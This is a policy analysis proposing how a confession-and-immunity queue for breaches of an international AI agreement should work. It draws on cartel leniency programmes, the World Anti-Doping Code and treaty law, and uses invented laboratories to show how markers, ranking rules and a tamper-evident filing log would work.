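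A filer that receives immunity must not keep what it gained from the breach. Otherwise a laboratory could train a forbidden model in secret, confess the day after training ended, and use the model without paying a fine. US cartel applicants must promptly report what they discover and use their best efforts to repay the people they harmed. The equivalent here would be to surrender or destroy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) under inspection, and to stop using any research results that the agreement forbids. Research results are much harder to take back than weights, which is a reason to give less than full immunity to a laboratory that waited until the project was complete to confess.

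The filer normally has to leave the cartel as well, though the OECD's staff note that authorities may let it stay in briefly so that investigators can prepare raids. An AI body should be less willing to allow this. If the training run itself is dangerous, the body should have it stopped at once, even if that warns the other participants.

It would be better to let participants seek leniency through the queue even for the gravest breaches, but with heavier conditions, such as longer monitoring of the filer's data centres. Secrecy does the most harm in these cases, and a participant who cannot escape punishment has the least reason to confess.

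Countries disagree about whether ringleaders should be eligible for leniency. The United States refuses it to anyone who coerced others, and also to a clear leader or originator. According to the OECD's survey, some other jurisdictions exclude only those who coerced others. Excluding leaders seems fair, and may deter people from becoming leaders because they could not later escape punishment by confessing. But a leader who cannot get immunity also cannot betray his partners in exchange for it, which makes him safer to conspire with. Regulators may also lose his evidence, which tends to be the best.

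A US-style exclusion of originators would have a larger drawback with AI, because it would keep out the organisation that holds the logs. The laboratory that wanted the model will nearly always originate the breach, while the chip dealer and the data-centre owner follow its lead. The AI queue should therefore exclude only those who forced others to take part, such as a director who threatened his engineers.

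Repeat offenders need a different rule. The Justice Department does not automatically bar them from leniency, but it weighs a company's criminal history when deciding whether Type B leniency would be fair. Some authorities encourage further confessions through "amnesty plus", which lets a company that is too late for immunity in one cartel report a second, unknown cartel and receive immunity for the second and a larger penalty reduction for the first.

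The same offer would help to clear out old AI breaches, but it would be dangerous for new ones, because a rich laboratory could break the rules and confess every year. A laboratory that has already received immunity should therefore be able to receive it again only for a breach that began before that grant. For a breach that began later, it should get at most a reduced penalty.

### How much a filer must say, and how soon

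Authorities that require little information for a marker receive reports sooner, but some of those reports are wrong. The OECD's staff examined 43 jurisdictions with marker systems in 2014. Twelve were flexible about what a filer had to provide, and 31 listed the facts they required. The list that many European authorities follow includes the cartel's products, territories, duration and other members, and any applications to other authorities.

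| | United States | European Commission | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts needed for a marker | General nature of the conduct, the industry or product, and the filer's identity | A set list of facts | A set list of facts |
| Must the filer justify needing a marker? | No | Yes | No |
| Usual time to perfect it | 30 days, with extensions | Decided case by case, with extensions | 8 weeks |
| Date of the information | Policy from 2022; usual time from 2014 | 2014 | 2014 |

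The US policy remains in force, and the department's leniency page lists guidance from January 2023 as current. The United States used to give some anonymous applicants a marker for two or three days, as the OECD's survey describes, but JD Supra reports that under the revised guidance an applicant must "identify itself". In September 2025, officials signalled that leniency might soon go only to applicants who testify before a grand jury and, if necessary, at trial, according to Mondaq's *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment*. The OECD's staff cautioned that their survey entries might not reflect current practice, so a designer should check the European rules before copying them.

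The Commission defended its stricter approach by arguing that companies should race to supply evidence, not merely to get a place in the queue. The American Bar Association, which represents US lawyers, complained in 2006 that the Commission's draft rules put a "pre-race obstacle course" in front of applicants, who might need weeks to collect the required facts. Germany's competition authority reported good results from an automatic marker that required no justification, and the flood of baseless markers that critics had feared did not come. In the United States, Scott Hammond, then a senior cartel prosecutor, estimated in 2012 that a third of applicants never perfected their markers. Most applicants had learned of the conduct only a week or so earlier, and some found on closer study that nobody had broken the law.

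One wasted marker in three is acceptable in return for early warning, provided that an abandoned place passes quickly to the next filer. The time allowed to perfect a marker matters more. The OECD's 2014 range ran from two weeks to 90 days, within which South Korea allowed 15 days, Australia 28 days and France two months. Many authorities, including the Commission, set no standard period. The OECD's staff warned that even a short period can be too long if other members of the cartel hear about the marker and destroy evidence. Requiring more facts at the start does not remove this risk, because the filer then has to question more of its own staff before anyone secures the evidence.

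AI makes that risk worse. An administrator can delete training logs in minutes, and a crew can empty a small server room in a night. Under the treaty text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, the chip register is updated every ninety days, so a violator with ninety days' warning could move its hidden chips and enter them in the next register as if it had just acquired them.

Filing should require very little at first, and a laboratory should secure the evidence before it has to explain it. It would get its marker as soon as it gave its name, the kind of breach, the approximate dates and the location of the chips and logs. It would then have 72 hours to copy the training logs, record the chips' serial numbers and list the people able to alter the logs or the chips. It could also give the international body a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits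 the file. This would let it prove later that the logs had not been altered since, without handing over trade secrets on the first day. A complete account, with interviews, would be due within 30 days, and the body could extend that deadline for a filer making a real effort.

These periods are judgements drawn from the cartel examples. A trial exercise with a willing laboratory would be a cheap way to test them. The 72-hour limit is the one to defend most firmly. A laboratory that misses it without a good reason should lose its place, because investigators may have lost their evidence through the delay.

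Individual filers need a lower evidence requirement. Larch's engineer cannot copy the company's logs without breaking her contract and possibly the law, and the US reward programme does not accept illegally obtained information. Baker and colleagues would likewise protect an employee who discloses models, data or code only if the disclosure goes through a system that preserves confidentiality. The engineer should be able to perfect her marker by giving an account that an inspector can check, with details such as the building, the dates, the names of colleagues and what the screens showed.

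She may also need to stay anonymous for longer than a company does. In 2014, 19 of the 43 jurisdictions let an anonymous caller at least find out whether a marker was available, but this meant a violator could call to learn whether an investigation had begun. For an individual, one official at the receiving body could record her identity under seal and issue a numbered marker, so investigators would know only the number until they needed her as a witness.

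## Decide how far the international marker binds national authorities

Suppose Larch files with the international body on Monday over an undeclared training run, and its chip supplier calls the national regulator on Tuesday. The agreement determines whether the regulator must still treat Larch as first. It could give the international marker any of five levels of force, and other fields have something close to a working model for each.

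| Strength | What the national authority must do | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, so the filer has to file again at home | EU leniency applications at the time of the DHL case |
| Notice only | Limit what it does with news of the filing | Information sharing among EU competition authorities |
| Place-holding | Keep the filer's place, then decide on immunity itself | Summary applications in the EU, and the one-stop marker that business advisers proposed |
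| Recognition | Honour the international body's grant of immunity | The World Anti-Doping Code |
| Removal | Stop acting on the case | Article 11(6) of EU Regulation 1/2003 |

### Markers that give the filer no place at home

An international marker with no effect on national queues is the easiest to negotiate, because no state gives anything up. It also leaves Larch in the same position as DHL in Italy, first in line at one authority but behind its rival at another.

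Under notice only, the international body would tell national authorities about Larch's filing, but Larch would still have no place in their queues. This can leave a filer worse off than if the marker had no effect. A regulator that hears of the confession can open its own investigation the next day, and immunity may no longer be available when Larch applies.

EU competition authorities faced this problem when they began sharing case information routinely in 2004. Under the Commission's notice on cooperation within their network, if an authority learns through the network of a case that began with a leniency application, it may not use that information to open its own investigation.

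The MIRI draft agreement contains a duty to share information but lacks the EU's rule against using it. Any agreement with such a duty needs that rule. Notice would then do little to encourage confessions, but it would let several countries coordinate the timing of their inspections without exposing the filer.

### Markers that keep the filer's place

Under a place-holding marker, national authorities must keep the filer's place but still decide whether to grant immunity. The EU has a version of this in Article 22 of Directive 2019/1, adopted almost three years after the DHL judgment. Member states had until February 2021 to write it into national law.

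A company that has applied to the Commission, either for a marker or with a full application, can send a summary application to national authorities if the Commission filing covers more than three member states. The summary gives the company's name and address, the other members of the cartel, the products and territories, the length and nature of the conduct, the countries where evidence is likely to be, and any leniency applications elsewhere. The national authority checks whether another applicant has already filed and tells the company. It can ask the company to clarify those items, but except in unusual cases it cannot demand a full application while the Commission is deciding whether to take the case. During that time the Commission is the company's main contact.

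If the Commission decides not to pursue some or all of the case, the national authority sets a reasonable period for a full application. A company that meets the deadline keeps the date and time of its summary application. Austria's delegates told the 2014 OECD meeting that summary applications, which already existed in some countries, could be seen as "markers with a European dimension".

Article 22 would probably not have protected DHL. An applicant keeps its filing date only if its national summary covers the same products, territories and period as its application to the European Commission, and DHL's Italian filing did not mention road freight. Applicants still have to send a separate document to each authority and keep them all consistent.

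The one-stop marker would remove that work. John Taladay, a competition lawyer, proposed it in 2012, and BIAC put it to the OECD two years later. The applicant would contact a clearinghouse, either the US Justice Department or the European Commission. The clearinghouse would collect the basic facts, record an official date and time, and alert only the participating authorities that the applicant had picked.

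BIAC gave the example of a company that picks 12 of 20 participating jurisdictions, perhaps because it does no business on some continents. It would be first in line in those 12, and first place in the other eight would stay open. An authority that already held an earlier marker for the same conduct could reject the new one on its own territory but could not cancel it elsewhere. The applicant would have to perfect its marker in each jurisdiction under local law.

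Letting the applicant choose which authorities its marker covers works well for a cartel member that knows where it sells, but less well for an AI laboratory. When Larch first filed, it had not discovered that the chips were missing from another country's register, so it would have left that country off its list. An AI marker should therefore keep the filer's place with every participating authority, including those the filer did not think to name.

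### Why no authority adopted the one-stop marker

The proposal seems to have gone no further than the 2014 discussion. According to the OECD's summary, BIAC said the idea had not yet received much attention, perhaps because many leniency programmes were still new. The delegates who responded were sympathetic but doubtful. Canada called it a worthy objective but questioned whether it would make enforcement more efficient. BIAC had written that the system could not work without the American and European authorities, but the EU's delegates thought it very difficult to achieve, and the chair, William Baer, who also headed the US Antitrust Division, was doubtful.

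The EU's main objection is that checking with every other authority would take time and risk leaks. This is a serious objection to a marker that guarantees first place everywhere, but a weaker one to BIAC's version. Under that version, the clearinghouse does not need to check before granting a marker, because an authority with an earlier filer rejects it in its own jurisdiction.

The alert could still leak. An AI queue could reduce that risk if the international body kept the list itself instead of sending alerts. A national authority that received a later confession would ask the body whether anyone already held a place for that training run. Only that authority would enquire, and it would already know about the breach. The body would have to answer at any hour, and authorities would have to trust its records.

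Canada pointed out that in countries that treat cartels as crimes, the prosecutor often grants immunity, not the competition authority that receives the marker request. AI regulators would face the same problem in full. Those countries also tend to ask for less evidence at the marker stage and more later, while countries with administrative fines do the opposite. Different thresholds matter less for AI, because no state yet has a confession programme for breaches of an AI agreement, and the founders could agree on one threshold before any state had an existing system to defend. BIAC suggested using the Commission's list of required facts as the common standard, because it covers nearly everyone else's. An AI agreement should choose the lighter requirements set out earlier, or the most demanding regulator will set the standard for all of them.

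According to the 2014 discussion, the US authorities normally grant markers orally because applicants fear that written messages could reach their opponents in a lawsuit. Most applicants to the Commission also choose to apply orally. Any alert the international body sends should therefore contain little more than a marker number, a time, and the conduct and places concerned. Some authorities also cannot share a filer's identity without its consent, so when Larch files, it should sign one waiver that lets the body and the national authorities discuss the case with each other.

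The case for trying an international marker is that it would take little effort to set up. The OECD's staff wrote that most jurisdictions would not need new legislation, since an authority can usually change its marker procedure informally. They suggested starting with a few authorities that already trust each other and adding more over time.

The EU is revising Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the Commission and national authorities share competition cases, but the revision is unlikely to produce a one-stop marker. The European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), a call for evidence from that July, lists options for preserving digital evidence, summoning witnesses, acting faster in urgent cases and simplifying access to files. None concerns leniency or markers. Summary applications would in any case stay in the separate directive.

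The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, consult the European Parliament late in the year and leave member states to agree the text from 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* also gave the third quarter as the expected date. In April 2026 the Commission's web page *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* listed only consultations and earlier evaluations. The third quarter has now ended, and no proposal appears to have come out. When the Commission does publish one, it could still include leniency rules that the consultation did not mention.

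### Recognising the immunity itself

Under recognition, the international body would decide whether Larch deserved immunity, and national authorities would have to honour the decision. The World Anti-Doping Code, the common rulebook of international sport, treats decisions about athletes this way. The article numbers below refer to the 2021 edition, which a revised Code replaces in January 2027.

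Under Article 15, a doping decision by one signatory, such as a national anti-doping agency or an international sports federation, automatically binds every other signatory in every sport. If a national agency suspends a swimmer for four years, she cannot compete as a cyclist during that time, and the cycling federation does not hold a second hearing. A decision to suspend or lift a penalty also binds the other signatories.

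Under Article 10.7 of the World Anti-Doping Code, the body handling an athlete's case can suspend up to three-quarters of the ban if the athlete's help leads to a case against someone else. An athlete with a lifetime ban must still serve at least eight years. In exceptional circumstances, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees the Code, can agree to a larger reduction or to no ban at all, and nobody can appeal against that decision. If the athlete stops cooperating, the original penalty returns. A single deal therefore holds in every sport that has signed the Code. But the Code has no queue, and the size of the reduction depends on the seriousness of the offence and the value of the help.

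Recognition works in sport partly because the main punishment is exclusion from competition, which sports bodies control. Sports bodies also agree to the Code as a condition of taking part. WADA can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport if a national agency has been too lenient. Without that check, one weak agency's leniency could bind all the others. The Russian doping scandal, in which the state protected its own athletes, showed how much recognition depends on the honesty of whoever makes the first decision.

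The World Anti-Doping Code does not bind prosecutors. Governments support it through a UNESCO convention, which attaches the Code for information without making it binding on states. A 2020 US law makes doping conspiracies at major international competitions a crime, and an athlete's deal with WADA would not stop a prosecution under that law.

Some punishments under an AI agreement would resemble a sporting ban. States could bar a laboratory from buying advanced chips, using monitored data centres or employing accredited researchers. For these bans, a single decision valid in every country makes sense, because a laboratory gains little from forgiveness elsewhere if the country that makes the chips still bars it from buying them. Fines and prison terms are different because they depend on each country's own laws and courts.

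Article 23 of the same EU directive that created the current rules on summary applications comes closer to recognition in ordinary law. When a company applies for immunity, member states must protect its current and former managers and staff from individual penalties, provided they cooperate and meet the other conditions. This protection can apply when the company has applied to one authority and the person faces a penalty in another country. For criminal penalties, however, a state can choose a weaker rule that lets its authorities reduce the punishment, to respect the basic principles of its legal system. EU states kept this exception for criminal cases even though they already share a court and a large body of law.

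### Removing the case from national authorities

Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003 goes further than recognition because it takes a case away from national authorities once the Commission opens formal proceedings. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first. In countries where the authority has to ask a court to impose the fine, the authority must withdraw its request once the Commission opens proceedings.

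Removal leaves only one decision on the company's fine, so a company that files first with the Commission need not worry that a national regulator would have ranked another company first. But removal takes effect only when the Commission opens proceedings, which may be long after the filing, and it covers only the conduct that the Commission takes on. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Slovak Telekom* (2021) that a national authority can still act over a different product, territory or period, as Italy's authority did over road freight. Companies therefore need summary applications even in a system with removal.

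On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed extending the same approach to consumer law. According to the National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*, the proposals would let the Commission investigate large companies for breaches that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, representing two-thirds of the EU's population. Once the Commission opened proceedings, national authorities would lose competence over the same company and facts. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposals.

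An international AI body that takes cases away from national authorities needs the power to fine, because otherwise nobody would punish the participants. The MIRI drafts give that power to national agencies, so if the international body took over a case, one participant's confession would give all of them immunity, and nobody would have a reason to confess first.

Removal already exists for some AI rules inside the EU. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build on. If a breach of the AI agreement also broke those obligations, the laboratory would deal with one authority in the EU instead of 27.

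### What domestic law would allow

A government can sign an agreement that makes markers binding and still be unable to make its own courts or prosecutors respect them. The leading U.S. case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled in 2004 that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners about their right to contact their consulate, and that it must have their convictions and sentences reviewed. José Medellín, on death row in Texas, asked for that review, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to provide it.

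The US Supreme Court held six to three in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that neither the international ruling nor the president's instruction overrode Texas's limits on repeated appeals, and Texas executed Medellín that August. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise of future action by the government, not as an order that American judges could enforce. Judges can enforce a treaty only if it is self-executing, meaning its terms show it should operate directly as domestic law, or if Congress passes a statute to implement it.

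The situation in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, is closer to that of an international AI body. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties approve limited uses of banned chemicals at their regular meetings. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that a US rule on the pesticide methyl bromide ignored conditions the parties had set. The court held that the parties' decisions at these meetings were political commitments between governments, not law it could enforce. Treating them as law would have raised a serious constitutional problem, because the parties would in effect have been making US law without Congress.

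A marker that the body issued years after ratification would look much like one of those decisions. If the agreement only required countries to respect markers, Larch would probably have no remedy against a federal prosecutor who ignored one. A state with its own AI law could also prosecute Larch despite any promise from the Justice Department, and *Medellín* itself was about a state that refused to follow an international court's judgment.

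Congress could solve much of this for a place-holding marker with a short statute requiring federal and state prosecutors to treat the filer as having applied at the time recorded on the international marker. Courts would then be enforcing an American law, and the international body would supply only the filing time. A statute that made the body's grant of immunity final would be much easier to challenge, because it would let the body decide who deserves punishment under American law. No court has ruled on either kind of statute, so this is an assessment of legal risk, not settled law.

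Without a statute, the Justice Department could promise to honour the date as a matter of policy, which is how its own leniency programme works. A later administration could withdraw the policy, so the filer should also get a written commitment. The department signed a leniency agreement with the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen, later revoked it, and obtained an indictment in 2006. A federal judge dismissed the charges in 2007 because the company had kept its side of the agreement. Each national authority should therefore confirm the filer's place in the queue in a short letter as soon as it learns of the marker, because national courts are more likely to enforce a promise that their own authority made.

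EU law has a different restriction, which the Court of Justice calls the autonomy of EU law. No outside body may give binding rulings on what EU law means or on how the EU and its member states divide their powers. In Opinion 2/13 (2014), the Court rejected the terms for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the human rights court in Strasbourg could have ended up ruling on that division. In Opinion 1/17 (2019), it accepted the investment tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada, which could consider EU law only as a fact in the dispute and could not question the level of public protection the EU had chosen.

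A place-holding marker fits within these limits if the body records only who filed, when, and about which breach of the agreement. The body should not decide whether the conduct also broke the AI Act, or whether the Commission or a national regulator should handle it. Recognition would be harder to defend, because granting immunity from an EU fine involves a judgment about how EU law applies to the company. Removal by an outside body would be even harder to defend.

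Prosecutors' independence causes difficulty even in countries that otherwise welcome the agreement. Italy's constitution obliges prosecutors to bring criminal proceedings, and German law generally requires them to act when there is enough evidence of a crime. Prosecutors in these countries cannot ignore an offence just because an international body asks them to. Legislators would have to write the reward for confession into the criminal law, as a ground for ending the case or reducing the sentence. Estonia has done something like this for cartels. Its delegates told the OECD that prosecutors there could hold an applicant's place for as long as 30 days on request, though applicants had rarely asked. A designer should ask for the prosecutor's agreement as well as the regulator's, since a regulator's promise may have no effect in a criminal court.

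### The sovereignty objection

States regard punishment on their own territory as their business, and many would object to an international official deciding who escapes it. The EU faces this complaint even though it has its own parliament and court. In February 2026, Eunews reported that Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, had called limiting national competition authorities by centralising decisions in Brussels "a step in the wrong direction". Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, replied that the Commission did not envisage eliminating national powers. An AI body would face stronger resistance, particularly from the Trump administration.

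BIAC argued that the one-stop marker "would not require any sacrifice of sovereign authority". Each country would still decide whether to grant leniency and whether to prosecute, and could pursue any cartel it discovered in another way. It might also learn of cartels that nobody would otherwise have reported to it.

A regulator that must keep the place in the queue held by Larch, the company with the marker, cannot give immunity to a chip supplier that arrives later with better evidence. It has to wait for Larch to perfect its marker, and it cannot set its own terms and use each company's offer to get more from the other. These are real concessions, though they last only weeks if the deadlines are short. In return, the regulator still decides whether Larch goes unpunished, which is the decision voters and courts care about.

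A marker should also not limit a regulator's power to stop a breach. If Larch is still conducting a dangerous training run, the regulator must be able to shut it down and secure the chips at once, whoever filed first. A government that feared losing this power would have good reason to reject the whole arrangement, and a filer has no legitimate interest in weakening the regulator's power.

The filer has the opposite worry. A regulator could keep Larch's place for thirty days, read its account of the breach and then refuse immunity for reasons Larch could not have predicted. To prevent this, the agreement should list the permitted grounds for refusal: a missed deadline, incomplete cooperation, forcing others to take part in the breach, failing to stop it or give up the gains from it, or an earlier grant of immunity that rules out another. The regulator would have to give its reasons in writing.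 If it refused on any other ground, it could not use what Larch supplied under the marker as evidence against Larch, though it could still prosecute with evidence it found independently.

### How much the remaining discretion costs

An invented example shows how much those grounds matter. Larch again faces five authorities and has an 80% chance of being first in each queue. Let *r* be the probability that an authority grants immunity to a filer in first place, and suppose each authority decides independently. With separate, independent queues, Larch's chance of full immunity is (0.8*r*)⁵. With a place-holding marker, there is one race but five decisions, so the chance is 0.8*r*⁵. With recognition, there is one race and one decision, so the chance is 0.8*r*.

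| Chance that a first-placed filer gets immunity (*r*) | Separate queues | Place-holding | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 80% | 80% |
| 99% | 31% | 76% | 79% |
| 95% | 25% | 62% | 76% |
| 80% | 11% | 26% | 64% |

A place-holding marker is worth nearly as much as recognition when authorities almost always honour first place. If each authority does so 95% of the time, the marker more than doubles Larch's chance compared with separate queues. At 80%, Larch has about a one-in-four chance, and a cautious board would probably stay silent. In practice, authorities would tend to refuse together, because a filer that hides evidence from one hides it from all of them. Place-holding would then look better than the table suggests.

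States that want confessions but insist on deciding immunity themselves can therefore get most of the benefit by making their decisions predictable. This may be easier to negotiate than recognition, since a government can commit to published criteria without accepting anyone else's decision. The same figures are a reason to avoid vague national security exceptions. If one of the five authorities refused half the time and the other four never did, Larch's chance under a place-holding marker would fall from 80% to 40%.

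### Match the strength to the punishment

The international marker should normally be place-holding. This fixes the problem that led DHL to lose its immunity, requires the fewest changes to domestic law among the options that keep a place, and leaves governments a decision they are unlikely to give up. For some punishments, though, a stronger or weaker marker makes more sense.

| Punishment | Who controls it | Effect of the international marker |
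|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring or other measures under the agreement | The agreement's council | The body's grant of immunity is final |
| Exclusion from chips, data centres or accreditation | States and suppliers that follow the agreement's rules | Recognition |
| Fines on companies | National regulators | Place-holding, with a short list of grounds for refusal |
| Prison and criminal fines | Prosecutors and courts | Place-holding, backed by a statute where prosecution is mandatory |
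| Damages claims | Victims and civil courts | No effect |

The top row needs a clause that binds the council as well as the technical staff. If a technical body granted Larch immunity and the council could still vote for measures against it, its immunity would depend on politics. The immunity should cover measures meant as punishment, but Larch would still have to accept inspections to verify that it has stopped.

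Recognition of exclusions should likewise come with conditions. A laboratory that confesses to hiding chips should not permanently lose access to all chips, because that would be a heavier penalty than most fines. But the body could require it to use only monitored facilities for several years. Every state would have to apply the same condition, or the laboratory could move to the country with the weakest supervision.

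States that already trust each other's courts could go further and agree separately to recognise one another's grants of immunity from company fines, without waiting for the rest. The international rule would still have to suit a state that trusts none of the others, and such a state is more likely to accept the date recorded by a marker than another authority's decision on immunity.

Criminal cases need the most preparation, because one prosecutor with no duty to respect the marker could make it worthless to the people whose evidence matters most. Before the queue opens, each participating state should publish a statement, signed by its prosecutors and its regulator, of what an engineer or director in first place can expect. A state that cannot promise immunity should say so and offer the largest reduction in penalty its law allows. An engineer's lawyer can rely on a guaranteed reduction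 of two-thirds, but not on a promise of immunity that the courts might ignore.

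## Rank the international queue against the national ones

A place-holding marker requires a national regulator to keep the filer's place in its queue, but it doesn't settle what happens when another participant has already taken that place by confessing to the regulator. The designer needs a rule for ranking the queues, and the choice affects which authority people confess to and how much harm one dishonest regulator can do.

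### Four ranking rules

Under *separate queues*, each authority ranks only the filings it has received, as competition authorities do today. The International Competition Network, a worldwide forum of competition agencies, says in its *Guidance on Enhancing Cross-Border Leniency Cooperation* (2020) that an application to one agency never counts as an application to another, so a company should apply to every agency that might be relevant.

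Under *international-first*, a marker from the international body outranks every national marker, even an older one.

Under *earliest-anywhere*, the earliest valid filing with any authority counts at all of them, for the part of the breach that it describes.

Under *home-first*, a national marker filed before the international one keeps its place in its own state, and the international marker takes first place everywhere else. BIAC proposed this rule to the OECD in 2014 as part of the one-stop marker.

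If states agree on no other rule, the queues stay separate, as DHL found in Italy. The founders of an AI agreement could choose one of the other three rules from the start.

### One breach and two laboratories

In an invented example, two laboratories, Aspen and Beech, secretly trained a model together. Their programme had three parts: a hidden cluster in state X, the training run on that cluster, and a false chip register in state Y. Both laboratories could face punishment for all three.

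On 1 March at 09:00 UTC, Aspen files with X's regulator about the cluster. Its lawyers have found the lease and the electricity bills but don't yet know what the chips were computing, so they mention nothing else. At 14:00 UTC, Beech files with the international body about the whole programme in X and Y. On 3 March, Aspen also files with the international body, for both states.

| Who is first? | Separate queues | International-first | Earliest-anywhere | Home-first |
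|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's regulator, hidden cluster | Aspen | Beech | Aspen | Aspen |
| X's regulator, training run | Nobody yet | Beech | Beech | Beech |
| Y's regulator, false register | Nobody yet | Beech | Beech | Beech |
| International body, hidden cluster | Beech | Beech | Aspen | Beech |
| International body, run and register | Beech | Beech | Beech | Beech |

Suppose X would fine each laboratory 40 million for the cluster and 60 million for the run, Y would fine each 50 million for the register, and only the first filer escapes a fine. Under international-first, Beech pays nothing and Aspen pays 150 million. Under either earliest-anywhere or home-first, Beech pays 40 million and Aspen pays 110 million. Those two rules give different results only at the international body, where they determine which laboratory escapes extra monitoring or other measures over the cluster.

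### What each rule rewards

With separate queues, both laboratories have confessed to the whole programme by 3 March, but Y's queue is still empty. The next party to telephone Y's regulator takes first place there, even if it is a chip supplier that knows only about the register. The rule rewards filers with enough lawyers to contact every authority on the same morning.

An international-first rule makes Aspen's phone call worthless within five hours. By then Aspen has admitted to the hidden cluster, and X's regulator may have copied the records. The International Competition Network expects agencies to give applicants as much certainty as possible that they will not end up worse off than companies that refuse to cooperate, but Aspen might be worse off. The rule also encourages overtaking, because if news of Aspen's call leaks, Beech can file internationally that afternoon and take every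 place. Laboratories would soon avoid national regulators, and the regulators would have little reason to join the system.

Some proposals give the international marker less power than that. Lacerda (2014), in *The Leniency Programs and the Creation of a One-Stop Shop for Markers*, suggested that an international organisation should declare who is first, and that national authorities should check its database before granting a marker. The check would stop a later national filer from overtaking Beech, but it would not require X's regulator to cancel the marker it had already given Aspen.

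An earliest-anywhere rule rewards speed and lets people confess to whichever authority they know. An engineer who has heard of her country's regulator but not the international body could call the regulator without losing her place in the queue. Patent law already uses a version of this rule. Under the Paris Convention, an inventor who files in one member country has twelve months to file in the others and keep the date of the first filing.

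*Time for a Global "One-Stop Shop" for Leniency Markers* (Taladay, 2012), the article behind BIAC's proposal, used a related patent system as its model. Inventors can file one international application, and national offices recognise its date but decide for themselves whether to grant the patent. Taladay also mentioned a "first to file" version for confessions but did not develop it, partly because it would need some way to make the filer move quickly. The 72-hour deadline for securing evidence would do that. In 2018 BIAC again asked agencies to consider a shared process, which would fix an applicant's priority date and hold it for a set period.

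Patents are a weaker guide on proof. Patent offices normally publish an application's full written description, so rivals can check what the inventor described and when, but a confession may be a phone call that stays secret for years.

Home-first lets X's regulator keep the promise it made to Aspen at 09:00. It also rewards filing early with the international body, because a place in that queue holds in every state where nobody else has filed. The drawback is that it can split the result, which BIAC itself called the foremost problem with separate queues. Aspen and Beech would each have reason to confess some things and play down others. Taladay worried particularly about newer agencies, whose main witness may be "pulling punches" to protect itself in a country with heavier penalties.

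*Directive (EU) 2019/1* (2019) offers a way to soften this. If a later applicant supplies compelling evidence of extra facts that increase the fines, the authority must ignore those facts when it sets that applicant's own fine. X's regulator could treat Beech the same way, fining it for the cluster as if nobody had used the cluster for a forbidden run. Beech would still pay something, so home-first will lose some confessions that international-first would bring in. Home-first is still the better starting point, because it breaks no regulator's promise and limits what a dishonest regulator can do.

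### How a regulator could backdate a marker

Suppose Aspen called nobody on the morning of 1 March. Beech files internationally at 14:00, and X's regulator soon learns of it because it has to hold Beech's place in line. An official who wants to protect Aspen, the country's largest laboratory, calls its director. Aspen's lawyers dictate a one-page confession, and the official writes 09:00 at the top. Filers often confess by phone to keep documents out of later lawsuits, so the official's note may be the only record of the time. Nobody outside the office could tell this backdated filing from an honest one.

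The forged filing can be more complete than an honest one, because the official has learned what Beech reported and Aspen's note can cover the run and the register as well as the cluster. Under earliest-anywhere, Aspen would then pay nothing and Beech would pay 150 million. Under home-first, the false time would work only in X, where it would cost Beech 100 million, and Beech would keep its places in Y and at the international body. Under international-first, the forgery would achieve nothing.

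Earliest-anywhere also increases the number of officials who have to be honest. Suppose 20 regulators take part and each has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of backdating a marker for a laboratory it favours. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A backdated marker from any of the 20 could take Beech's place in every country, even if that regulator's state had nothing to do with the breach.

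Written receipts would not prevent this. If an applicant asks, national authorities in the EU must confirm in writing the date and time of the application. The receipt protects the applicant from an official who later denies receiving the call, but an official who is helping Aspen would sign a false receipt.

### A shared log of filing times

Under home-first alone, Aspen gets no credit abroad for an honest call at 09:00. A shared log of filings could fix this without requiring other states to trust the regulator's clock. A national filing would count in its own state from the moment the regulator received it, and in other states from the moment it entered the log.

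The log has to be tamper-evident, meaning that anyone with a copy of its earlier records can detect a later change. While Aspen's lawyer is on the phone, the official in X types the minimum facts and reads them back. Software adds a long random number to the text and turns the result into a cryptographic hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that a laboratory would use to protect its training logs. Without the random number, a spy could hash a likely confession and see whether it matched an entry. The software sends the hash to the international body, whose computer returns a signed receipt with the time.

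Once a minute, the body's computer hashes the new entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. It combines that hash with the previous minute's digest to make a new digest, which it sends to every participating state. It sends a digest even if nobody has filed, and every digest is the same length, so states cannot tell how many people have confessed. If 1,024 entries arrived in one minute, the body could still prove that Aspen's was among them by showing ten intermediate hashes.

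An official who invented a 09:00 entry in the afternoon would have to alter the digest that every state received at about 09:01 and the 300 or so that followed, but the other states would still have their original copies. The international body's own staff could insert a false entry only within the current minute.

The web already relies on logs of this type. Browsers such as Chrome accept a website's security certificate only if the issuing company has entered it in public logs that outsiders can monitor. Backdating is a known fraud among certificate issuers. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded that the Chinese company WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated security method, and stopped trusting the company's new certificates.

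In the example, if X's regulator logs Aspen's call at 09:02, Aspen is first for the cluster in every state. If it logs the call at 15:00, Aspen is first only in X. An official who forges a 09:00 filing after hearing about Beech cannot log it before 14:00, so the forgery works only in X. States that trust the log could agree to use its times in their national queues too, which would remove even that advantage. A state whose courts require the regulator's own record could opt out of that part.

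### Sealed entries and the cost in secrecy

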